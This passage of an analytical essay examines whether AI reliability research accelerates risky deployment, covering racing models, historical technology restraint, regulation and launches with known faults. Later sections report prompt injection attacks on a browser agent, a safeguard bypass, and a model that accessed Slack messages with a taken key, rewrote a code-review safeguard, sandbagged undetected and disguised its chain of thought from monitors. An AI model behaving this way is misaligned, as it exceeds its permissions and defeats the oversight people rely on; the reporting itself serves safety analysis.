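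The example also exposes an ambiguity in the inevitability premise. The developer would have released the capability-10 system with or without the technique, but the technique also determines whether it releases the capability-20 system now or later. A defender of reliability work therefore has to show that the more capable system would have been released at about the same time without the technique.

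Buck Shlegeris's 2023 talk imagined a hurried laboratory with careless rivals. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, he instead describes a developer limited by how much usefulness it will give up for safety. It therefore chooses the measures that add the most safety for each unit of usefulness lost. People who want it to be safer can invent measures that add more safety for the same sacrifice, or persuade it to sacrifice more. At the extreme, a bigger sacrifice could mean not deploying a model at all.

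If the size of the sacrifice stays fixed, a better technique lowers the risk and none of the gain goes to capability. If the level of risk stays fixed, as in the 2% example, all of the gain can go to capability. The two models give different results for reliability research because they hold different things constant. A real company may do something in between, which can't be derived from a formula but might be inferred from its past decisions.

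Shlegeris offers two reasons why a developer might behave as his model assumes. The developer may share the safety researcher's values and beliefs but be in a hurry, for example because a competitor is a year behind and it thinks letting that competitor catch up would be disastrous. Or it may care much less about the risks but make concessions to people it needs. If valuable employees can threaten to quit, the company might agree to changes up to some total cost, and the employees would choose the ones they thought would improve safety most.

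Shlegeris thinks his model fails when the pressure comes from people who judge safety differently, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then chooses the least burdensome measures that satisfy them. It may choose a measure that is easy to explain and verify over one that prevents more accidents. Outside assessors have the same problem, because they must concentrate on risks they can justify to their own audience. Shlegeris considers it plausible that these cases matter more than the ones his model fits.

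He says a law that capped the yearly risk of an AI takeover at a fixed percentage would restore the simple trade-off, but he doesn't expect such a law. He expects companies to run risks of roughly 10% or 20% a year, and he thinks governments that believed this would take far more drastic action than setting a cap. He would therefore judge some proposals mainly by how hard it is to get a company to adopt them. He has also become less attached to the hope that a few insiders will reduce risk with techniques that require little sacrifice, and more interested in pushing companies to make larger sacrifices.

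### The models of 2026

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate how much racing adds to the danger. He models three laboratories over the period in which AI progresses from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Spending more gets it to the end of the period sooner and improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but leaves less time to learn about safety. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

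How much safety would a month's delay have to buy before a laboratory accepted it? Under a common rule that sets one pace for everyone, the answer is just r, the monthly rate at which the industry discounts future profits. For a laboratory in a race with N competitors, counting itself, the answer is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here κ measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. The discount rate rises from r to Nr because each laboratory counts only its own share of the hazard it adds by moving faster. With Gan's numbers, discounting contributes 0.25% a month, the uncounted hazard 0.5% and the contest 7.5%. The total is about 8.3%, 33 times what the common rule would require.

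| Condition | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If each laboratory already has to count all the hazard it causes, removing the contest closes a further 39% of the gap, because the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects. The contest's share of the gap, averaged over the two orders, is 65%. When Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the average falls to 44%.

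These figures depend heavily on their inputs. The 75% comes from a worked example by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore can't show that real laboratories race because of a prize. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed race. Gan reports that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, though he argues that the figure for a full-speed race should be higher.

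The paper directly tests whether laboratories race faster when safety research becomes more productive. Suppose each month of safety research produces 25% more knowledge. If the laboratories kept their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements that Gan tries, faster racing offsets between 26% and 34% of the gain, which is substantial but far from all of it. With the largest improvement, which doubles the yield of safety research, the laboratories are already using all the computing power they can on capability, so they cannot offset more.

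One laboratory's restraint also reduces the risk more than a strict reading of the inevitability premise implies. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, though this is only 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House accord of September 2026 and expects that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

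In these calculations, adding competitors raises the chance of catastrophe. Two laboratories race at 11% with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four race at the maximum of 95% with an 81% chance. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reached a related result earlier in 2026. According to Gan's summary, they found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. In Gan's model, each laboratory keeps its own computing power as others join, so the two results agree under different assumptions.

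Fudenberg and Koh, also writing in 2026, study two firms that share the danger of a disaster and choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold. By Gan's account, the firms can keep racing forever when the danger is low, but not when it is high. If that is right, a technique that makes disaster less likely could lead cautious firms to resume racing, which is close to what critics of reliability work fear.

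Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to hold back, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous. The results probably differ because Armstrong and colleagues model a race that happens once, while Fudenberg and Koh model firms that make the same choice repeatedly. In a single race, a firm that sees a close rival has a reason to gamble. When the choice is repeated, each firm will hold back only if it can see that the other is still doing so.

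### A race among volunteers

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in such a race and reported the results in July 2026 in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people between June 2024 and July 2025 through Prolific, a website for finding research volunteers. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Each participant represented a company and played against one other participant. Participants earned £2 for about twenty minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5.

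In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

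A player who won or tied the race could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it, while losers faced no setback. The risk grew with the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. For someone who always chose Unsafe, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These rules strongly reward being slightly less careful than the other player. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them plays Unsafe just once, that player wins outright, with a 10% risk of a setback and an expected payoff of 99 units. It's not surprising that people often chose Unsafe even in the most dangerous group.

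The results supported neither of the hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%, a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations. Their appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, didn't predict how they played. The 10% group, which the researchers added afterwards, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. It differed from each of the other groups by about a third of a standard deviation, which was only just statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

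The findings about rivalry came from exploratory analyses. In a model that treats each influence separately, players had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Race position had a less consistent effect. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for the player's first move. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates instead link being ahead with more Unsafe play. In the model the researchers had planned beforehand, the effects of the opponent's move and of race position both narrowly missed significance.

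The title's claim that falling behind "drives" unsafe choices is therefore stronger than the evidence. The researchers warn that the associations aren't causal, because each choice depends on everything both players did earlier. They also built a simulation in which players copy successful strategies. It reproduced the broad differences between the groups, but it fitted best when the simulated players' choices included a lot of randomness.

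A game like this can show that people with no special taste for risk may still respond to a rival's Unsafe choice by choosing Unsafe themselves. Many of the volunteers did so, although they alone would bear any setback from their choice. The game can't show how strongly competition affects a company. Every player had a rival, so there was no group without rivals for comparison. A company also has a board, staff, regulators and a reputation to consider, and much more than a few pounds at stake. Much of the damage from an AI accident would fall on other people, which could make a company less careful than a volunteer who bears the whole loss. As in the 2013 model, players also couldn't refuse to race.

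The comparison between the 60% and 10% groups is the closest the experiment comes to testing risk compensation. Multiplying the maximum risk by the share of Unsafe choices gives an average risk of about 33.5% in the 60% group. The same behaviour would have given 5.6% in the 10% group. The actual figure was 6.4%, so the extra Unsafe play offset only about 3% of the reduction in risk. But the groups weren't well matched. The researchers collected their data at different times, and 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, against 23% of the 60% group. The rules also limited how much of the reduction players could offset, because even constant Unsafe play could not take the risk above 10%. A company that gains a safer technique can go on to build a more powerful system, but the volunteers had no such option.

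## Technologies that were held back, and who could hold AI back

Unlike the players in these races, societies can refuse a technology. Some have given up a great deal of money to do so, which makes history a better test of the inevitability premise than a model in which somebody always builds. But "inevitable" can mean four different things when people say it of a powerful AI system:

- somebody will build some version of it (existence)
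- one particular company will release it (developer)
- it will come out this year, or about when it otherwise would have (timing)
- most people and businesses will end up using it (general use)

The inevitability premise is about when a system will be deployed, so showing that somebody will build it eventually isn't enough. If a fault keeps it off the market for three years, that delay prevents three years of the harm the system would have done.

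### What societies gave up

Katja Grace argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that restraint in developing technology is common. Her examples of valuable technologies that people appear to have slowed down for safety or ethical reasons include genetically modified foods, fracking and human cloning. Countries have barely pursued cloning or genetically modifying people, even without an explicit agreement against it. When a scientist in China used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies, the authorities imprisoned him.

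Grace also thinks that economic forces are weaker than people suppose, even when nobody resists them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. The delay suggests that a rival won't always take the place of a developer that holds back within months. But no group of well-funded companies was racing to make penicillin.

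Grace co-founded AI Impacts, a research group whose *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held off because of harms to others. The project's researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied three technologies closely. The figures below are the project's own rough estimates, from his case studies and the overview in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

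| Case | Value forgone | Who held it back | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, United States | Tens of billions of dollars and 2,000 to 20,000 lives a year | Safety regulators, after local protests | Late 1970s |
| Nuclear power, Germany | $3.4 billion and 1,100 lives a year, from closing half the plants | The government, after mass protests | 2011 |
| Nuclear power, Italy | €1.8 billion a year | Voters | 1987 |
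| Cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Climate scientists and environmental groups | 1974 |
| Infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives | Research ethics boards | 1974 |

The same overview lists human genetic engineering and, in some countries, genetically modified crops as plausible cases that the project has not investigated, so there is much less evidence about them.

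Nuclear power is the most useful comparison because countries with access to the same technology made different choices. France turned to it after the 1973 oil crisis and eventually drew 70% of its electricity from it, as Heninger recounts in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). Italy voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and had shut all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected them in 2011. Someone who called nuclear power inevitable in 1950 would have been right that it would exist, but wrong that Italy would use it widely.

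The United States never banned nuclear power. From the early 1960s, protesters stopped individual plants but could not win nationally. Instead, the regulator kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. When Heninger wrote in 2023, construction had begun on only two reactors since 1978, and both were just starting up. His high estimate of what the country lost is generous because it assumes nuclear power would have replaced coal for a fifth of the country's electricity, saving $16 billion a year directly and about $30 billion in climate damage. Compared with natural gas, which has since displaced much of the coal, he finds that nuclear power would have saved almost nothing directly, but would have avoided about $20 billion a year in climate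 damage and saved 2,000 lives.

According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Chernobyl was a strong argument for building reactors responsibly, but much of the public took it as proof that nobody should build them at all. Germany decided on its final nuclear phase-out after the Fukushima accident in Japan. The Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation in that accident, while coal kills far more people in an ordinary year. Building fewer reactors also slowed safety work, because engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them safely and cheaply.

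If people judge AI as they judged nuclear reactors, a lower failure rate may speed up deployment less than critics of reliability work fear, and one spectacular accident could outweigh years of improvement. But the comparison is weak in one respect, because a company that uses an AI assistant sees its mistakes every day and buys more of it when the mistakes stop, while a household can't judge a reactor's safety from the electricity it receives.

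Opponents of geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) stopped it much earlier. Heninger's other case study, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), estimates that spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight would cost perhaps $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Large countries hold back because nobody has shown that the risks are small, and opposition from scientists and campaigners has prevented the experiments that might show it. Without those experiments, even a safer design can't win acceptance. The taboo weakened in 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke it, and the number of papers on geoengineering grew more than twentyfold within two years.

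Restraint affected only the timing of covid vaccines. Researchers could have tested them faster by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, which might have saved more than a month. The first such trial came only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts attributes this partly to ethics boards being blamed for approving harmful trials but not for blocking useful ones. The same companies still released the vaccines and billions of people took them, but even a month's delay did harm. Keeping a dangerous AI system off the market for a month could do as much good.

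These cases show that strong incentives can lose. They can't show how often, because the project went looking for technologies that people had resisted.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

AI Impacts concedes that the biggest doubt about its own cases is whether the people who decided would have gained much by going ahead. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which electricity companies can't charge for, whereas AI companies can charge their customers directly. In the discussion of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, one reader argued that politicians will find strict rules harder to support for AI than for reactors, because a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, much faster than with a reactor.

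AI is also easier to copy. Heninger argues in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that regulators can prevent innovation much more easily than they can stop an existing technology from spreading, because the designs are available and everyone can see the benefits. For AI, this makes publishing a model's weights the hardest step to undo. Before that point, the expense of developing AI helps regulators. AI Impacts expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better if powerful AI needs huge, conspicuous facilities. Even then, an inspector who can recognise a half-built reactor may not be able to tell a data centre training a dangerous model from one updating a search engine.

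Regulating AI as successfully as nuclear power might not be enough, either. Halving the number of nuclear power stations roughly halves the waste they produce, but a single AI system might endanger everyone, even if regulation prevented the others.

Military value gives governments a reason to go ahead even when their citizens object. Norms did not stop the Soviet Union from secretly researching biological weapons. Grace nevertheless thinks people assume too readily that rivalry forces both sides to build. In her simplest game, a player loses 1 unit by building, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other, so building is always the better choice. She then adds a 50% chance that, if anyone builds, both players lose 10 units in a disaster. If the rival builds, a player now expects to lose 6 by building and 10 by abstaining. If the rival abstains, the player expects to lose 1 by building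 and nothing by abstaining. Each player does best by copying the other, so both can hold back without a treaty.

The result depends on the chance of disaster, p. With Grace's payoffs, which she made up, building is the better choice whatever the rival does if p is below 45%, and the worse choice whatever the rival does if p is above 90%. If reliability research cut p from 60% to 40%, two rivals who had been holding back would now both build, and the danger would rise from zero to 40%. If the two rivals were already building, the danger would fall from 60% to 40%. Whether the research helps or harms in this example depends only on whether the rivals would have built anyway.

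Another of her models gives a result more favorable to safety research. In this model, one side's safety work is half as useful to its rival as to itself. In an example where the rival puts everything into capability, the other side does best by putting everything into safety and losing the race, because the winner then has half of full safety instead of none.

### Who can stop a release

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. But developers don't need its approval before launching a model, and its power covers only the European market.

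The United States showed in June 2026 that a government can stop a model without a law written for that purpose. Anthropic launched the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the government used export controls to forbid access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Amazon researchers had reported a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic objected that rival models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5.

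Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic had added a classifier, a second system that detects the reported trick and passes such requests to an older model, without changing Fable 5 itself. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that, according to the company, the classifier blocks the trick in more than 99% of tests. Mythos 5 stayed restricted to vetted American organisations. For Fable 5, robustness work helped remove an obstacle to deployment, much as one would expect from Wei Dai's argument. However, the obstacle lasted only 19 days, and if Anthropic was right about its rivals, hackers could have used other models in the meantime.

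Washington has otherwise relied on voluntary measures. In the same month, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine the most capable models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). In the White House accord that followed on 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not specify a common auditor or a single method, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests.

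An auditor might persuade a company to delay a model, but the accord doesn't force the company to do so. Even a binding rule about safety effort might achieve less than expected. In Gan's model of three racing laboratories, requiring each to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%, because the laboratories can still race.

### What the governments want

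Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused to slow down when Amodei first proposed it in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's response was also hostile. The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The complaint has some basis, since Amodei wants any slowdown to leave China behind. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he supports limits on China's access to advanced chips.

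In September the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI, and the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline could help to contain an accident, but it would not let either side stop the other from releasing an AI system. Grace argues, more hopefully, that if fear of China is all that prevents the United States from restraining AI, then China could propose that both slow down and expect the United States to agree. So far each government has treated the other's interest in slowing down as a tactic or a weakness.

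### "Infeasible and undesirable"

In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he thinks AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed the third. These are mostly reasons not to want a halt; only the danger from authoritarian states bears on whether a halt is feasible, which depends on whether those states would stop too.

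Amodei is more favourable to delay than he used to be. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Christiano's view that extra time is most useful near the end, but it also means that a fault that delays release now may improve safety more than it would have in 2018.

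His November proposals would give governments much more control over timing. They include risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, and evaluators working inside the companies. Anyone who wanted to use a new model to develop a more powerful one might also have to wait 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic had already called in June for an agency that could block or withdraw models, as aviation authorities can ground aircraft. The proposed rules would cover only developers above high thresholds for computing power and for revenue or research spending. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go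 further, with a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) writes, "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." He thinks new technologies develop toward profitable uses and that regulation changes which uses are profitable. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf particularly distrusts evaluators whom companies invite in. He argues that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, and that an evaluator at Anthropic who earned a fifth as much as the staff would eventually apply for a job there. He would rather existing regulators made companies liable for the harm their products do.

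Karpf offers no historical cases for his claim, and it is much easier to believe about a technology's general use than about its existence. Amodei's claim has the opposite weakness. Even if nobody can stop AI development, a government with the powers he proposes could decide whether a particular model came out this year, and a visible fault would give it a reason to refuse. Elon Musk drew a similar distinction when he endorsed the September essay, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He thought research was unlikely to slow but said companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A company might then still use a blocked model internally, so Amodei's proposal to assess risks before internal use matters as much as the power to block a launch.

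## Launches that went ahead with known faults

Few governments can yet block a model, so developers mostly decide which faults to accept. If a company knew about a fault and released the system anyway, fixing it earlier might have reduced the damage without changing the launch. But it might also have brought the launch forward or led the company to offer the system to more people. The launches below all went ahead, so they can't show how often a fault stops a launch.

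### Search engines in a hurry

Microsoft opened Bing Chat to people on a waiting list on 7 February 2023. More than two months earlier, a user had complained on Microsoft's public support forum that a Bing chatbot called Sidney was misbehaving, and had quoted its insults. Microsoft had been testing chatbots in India. It later acknowledged that small tests of Bing had included some answers from an early version of GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the February launch. The complaint is evidence that the company was told, but not that anyone who approved the launch had read it. In June 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing anonymous sources, that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing.

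At the launch of Bing Chat, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that a race was starting that day, and he told The Verge he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". Within days the chatbot had threatened some users and urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Microsoft explained that it had not fully foreseen such long conversations, in which the chatbot was most likely to go wrong. Ten days after the launch it limited each conversation to five questions, then gradually relaxed the limit. The fault therefore reduced what people could do with Bing Chat, but only after the launch. No public evidence suggests that Microsoft would have released a better-behaved chatbot sooner.

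In December 2022, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company had to move more conservatively than a start-up because wrong answers could damage its reputation, according to CNBC. Google had already built a capable chatbot but kept it from the general public, probably because it was unreliable. Then ChatGPT became popular, and Google released its own chatbot, Bard, on 21 March 2023.

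Bloomberg reported the following month that employees who tried Bard before the launch had called it "worse than useless" and asked the company not to release it. One said its advice on scuba diving could get people killed. Members of Google's responsible innovation team also judged that Bard wasn't ready. Their manager, Jen Gennai, told Bloomberg that she had added to their list of risks and sent it to senior executives, who approved a limited experiment with disclaimers. People in the United States and Britain could join a waiting list. Google dropped the waiting list in most countries in May, when it moved Bard to a stronger model.

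Bard gives the critics of reliability work some support, because a chatbot that made fewer things up might have reached the public in 2022, before Google felt threatened. By March 2023, the pressure on Google had grown enough that the same fault could limit the launch but no longer prevent it. Whether Google would have released the chatbot anyway therefore depends on the date, even within a period of a few months.

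Google launched AI Overviews, the summaries it places above its search results, to everyone in the United States on 14 May 2024. It had tested an earlier version with volunteers since May 2023, and its guide to that version listed invented facts among the known limitations. Soon after the launch, the feature advised people to put glue on pizza and to eat a small rock every day. The first came from an old joke on Reddit and the second from a satirical website. Google had known about the general fault before the launch, but not about these examples, which made it famous.

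Liz Reid, Google's head of search, wrote on 30 May that the company had tested the feature extensively but that millions of people had typed searches nobody expected. When asked how many rocks to eat, the system had relied on satire because few serious pages discuss the question. By then Google had made more than a dozen changes, including limits on jokes and forum posts as sources, and was showing summaries for fewer kinds of search. Reid also reported that summaries had broken Google's content rules in fewer than one in seven million of the searches where they appeared. That count leaves out answers that were wrong but broke no rules, so it can't show how much the changes helped.

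By October Google had extended AI Overviews to more than 100 countries. Better handling of satire would have spared it some embarrassment in May, but it had gone ahead despite a year of known errors. It is unclear whether Google would have expanded so quickly without the repairs.

### An update that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. That weekend, users posted conversations in which the updated model praised absurd business plans and congratulated people on dangerous decisions, such as stopping their medication.

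OpenAI published a detailed explanation on 2 May. Automated tests of the updated model's skills and behaviour had looked good, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, thought its behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, but no test before release measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and afterwards called this "the wrong call".

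How much OpenAI knew is disputed. OpenAI says its testers worried about tone and style but did not identify flattery as the problem. In November 2025 the New York Times, which had interviewed current and former employees, reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's personality had recognised the flattery and set up a chat channel to discuss it. If so, OpenAI released a version with a fault its own specialists had identified. OpenAI's written account shows only that it knew of the general risk and had heard a vague complaint about this version.

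OpenAI traced the fault partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this signal had weakened the main one, which had been keeping flattery in check. The trial with users was a poor safeguard because people often like being flattered, so a model that had learned to flatter them would tend to do well in it.

The explanation mentioned no competitor. According to the Times, people who tried the new version were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. That is a commercial reason to release an update even without a rival. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. It could withdraw the new version because it had not published the weights.

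Reliability research could have produced a better training method, which would have let OpenAI release the update on the same day without the flattery. It could also have produced a good test for flattery, which might have stopped the launch. Wei Dai recommends this second kind of work, which makes hidden faults visible. OpenAI promised afterwards to let problems of this kind block a launch even when the numbers looked good.

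Stopping the update wouldn't have kept anyone away from AI, though, because the hundreds of millions of people who already used ChatGPT would have gone on using the previous version. Deciding whether to release an update to a popular product is easier than deciding whether to release a new kind of system for the first time, because a short delay does little harm and the comparison is between two versions of the same system.

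### A browser with an unsolved problem

In October 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent that can click, fill in forms and shop while signed in to the user's accounts. In an attack called prompt injection, instructions hidden in a web page or an email can divert such an agent.

OpenAI had good evidence of the danger. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes a competition held that spring with support from several laboratories, including OpenAI. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on agents built from 22 models, and every model failed at least once. Instructions hidden in material the agent read worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for instructions typed directly to it. On the day of the launch, OpenAI warned that its safeguards would not stop every attack. The next day its head of information security,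 Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem".

The company did not cite competition as its reason for going ahead, although a smaller firm, Perplexity, had released an AI browser in July. The company limited the agent to paying customers and blocked it from running code, downloading files or installing extensions. The agent paused on sensitive sites such as banks, and users could choose to keep it signed out of their accounts.

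Outside researchers published successful prompt injection attacks within days of the launch. OpenAI then found more by training a model to invent them. In one, the attacker sent the user an email containing instructions for the agent. When the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it followed those instructions and sent the user's boss a letter of resignation. In December, two months after the launch, OpenAI released a model retrained to resist such attacks, but said that prompt injection would probably never be fully solved.

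Later models have become much harder to fool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) estimates that attackers given fifteen attempts succeeded in 27.0% of scenarios against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against its successor, GPT-6 Astra, using a set of attacks compiled by the security company Gray Swan. Even at the lower rate, an agent would be a bad choice for managing a bank account that a patient attacker might target.

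If OpenAI had insisted on a complete solution, Atlas might never have come out. OpenAI clearly limited the agent's permissions and audience because of the fault, so a more robust agent would probably have had more permissions and a larger audience. It would also have done less damage when attacked. OpenAI may have delayed the browser while it worked on safeguards, but it has not published an earlier target date that would show a delay.

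### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published a long account of GPT-6 Astra's faults on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model. It had earlier slowed the release because of Astra's cyber capabilities. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the top level of cyber capability in its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI had reason for caution, because in July other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test.

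By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In one test it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a single file. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks to strengthen its protections, which it now judged sufficient.

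Skill at hacking is not a reliability fault, since a perfectly obedient Astra would still be dangerous in the hands of a criminal. OpenAI therefore prepared for two dangers: that people would misuse Astra, and that Astra would attack something without permission. Reliability work bears on both, because a robust model resists attempts to trick it into helping and a well-behaved one stays within its instructions. The company's own tests, mostly run without its full safeguards, compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol:

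| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused disguised requests for help with hacking | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Mentioned being tested while doing those coding tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Controlled its written reasoning when told to | 16.1% | 60.9% |

Astra was better on the first three measures and worse on the last two. The serious misbehaviour included using a password-like key it had taken from a running service to read a user's Slack messages, and rewriting a safeguard so that unreviewed code could go live. The numbers are small, and OpenAI warned that results from its own engineers' tasks may not carry over to customers. Even taken at face value, the improvement would cancel out if Astra did a little more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor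 (73 divided by 34 is about 2.1). This holds only if each failure does the same damage, which is doubtful for a model so much better at breaking into systems.

The last measure in the table concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI uses other models as monitors to read this reasoning and flag any plan to do something forbidden. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell what the model is doing. The method depends on the model writing down its real reasons, so OpenAI tests whether a model can write something else. When told not to think about a history question, Astra filled its chain of thought with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

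Astra also tended to write less, and often left out the evidence a monitor needed. When OpenAI told it to do badly on a test deliberately, it could avoid detection even by monitors built to catch this. When told that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it sometimes wrote less of it. But Astra apparently could not disguise the long reasoning that a hard task requires, and in a test of sabotage, a sensitive monitor that also saw its actions caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI's scientists had understood the weakness for some time. Gizmodo noted that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had co-written a 2025 paper that described this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

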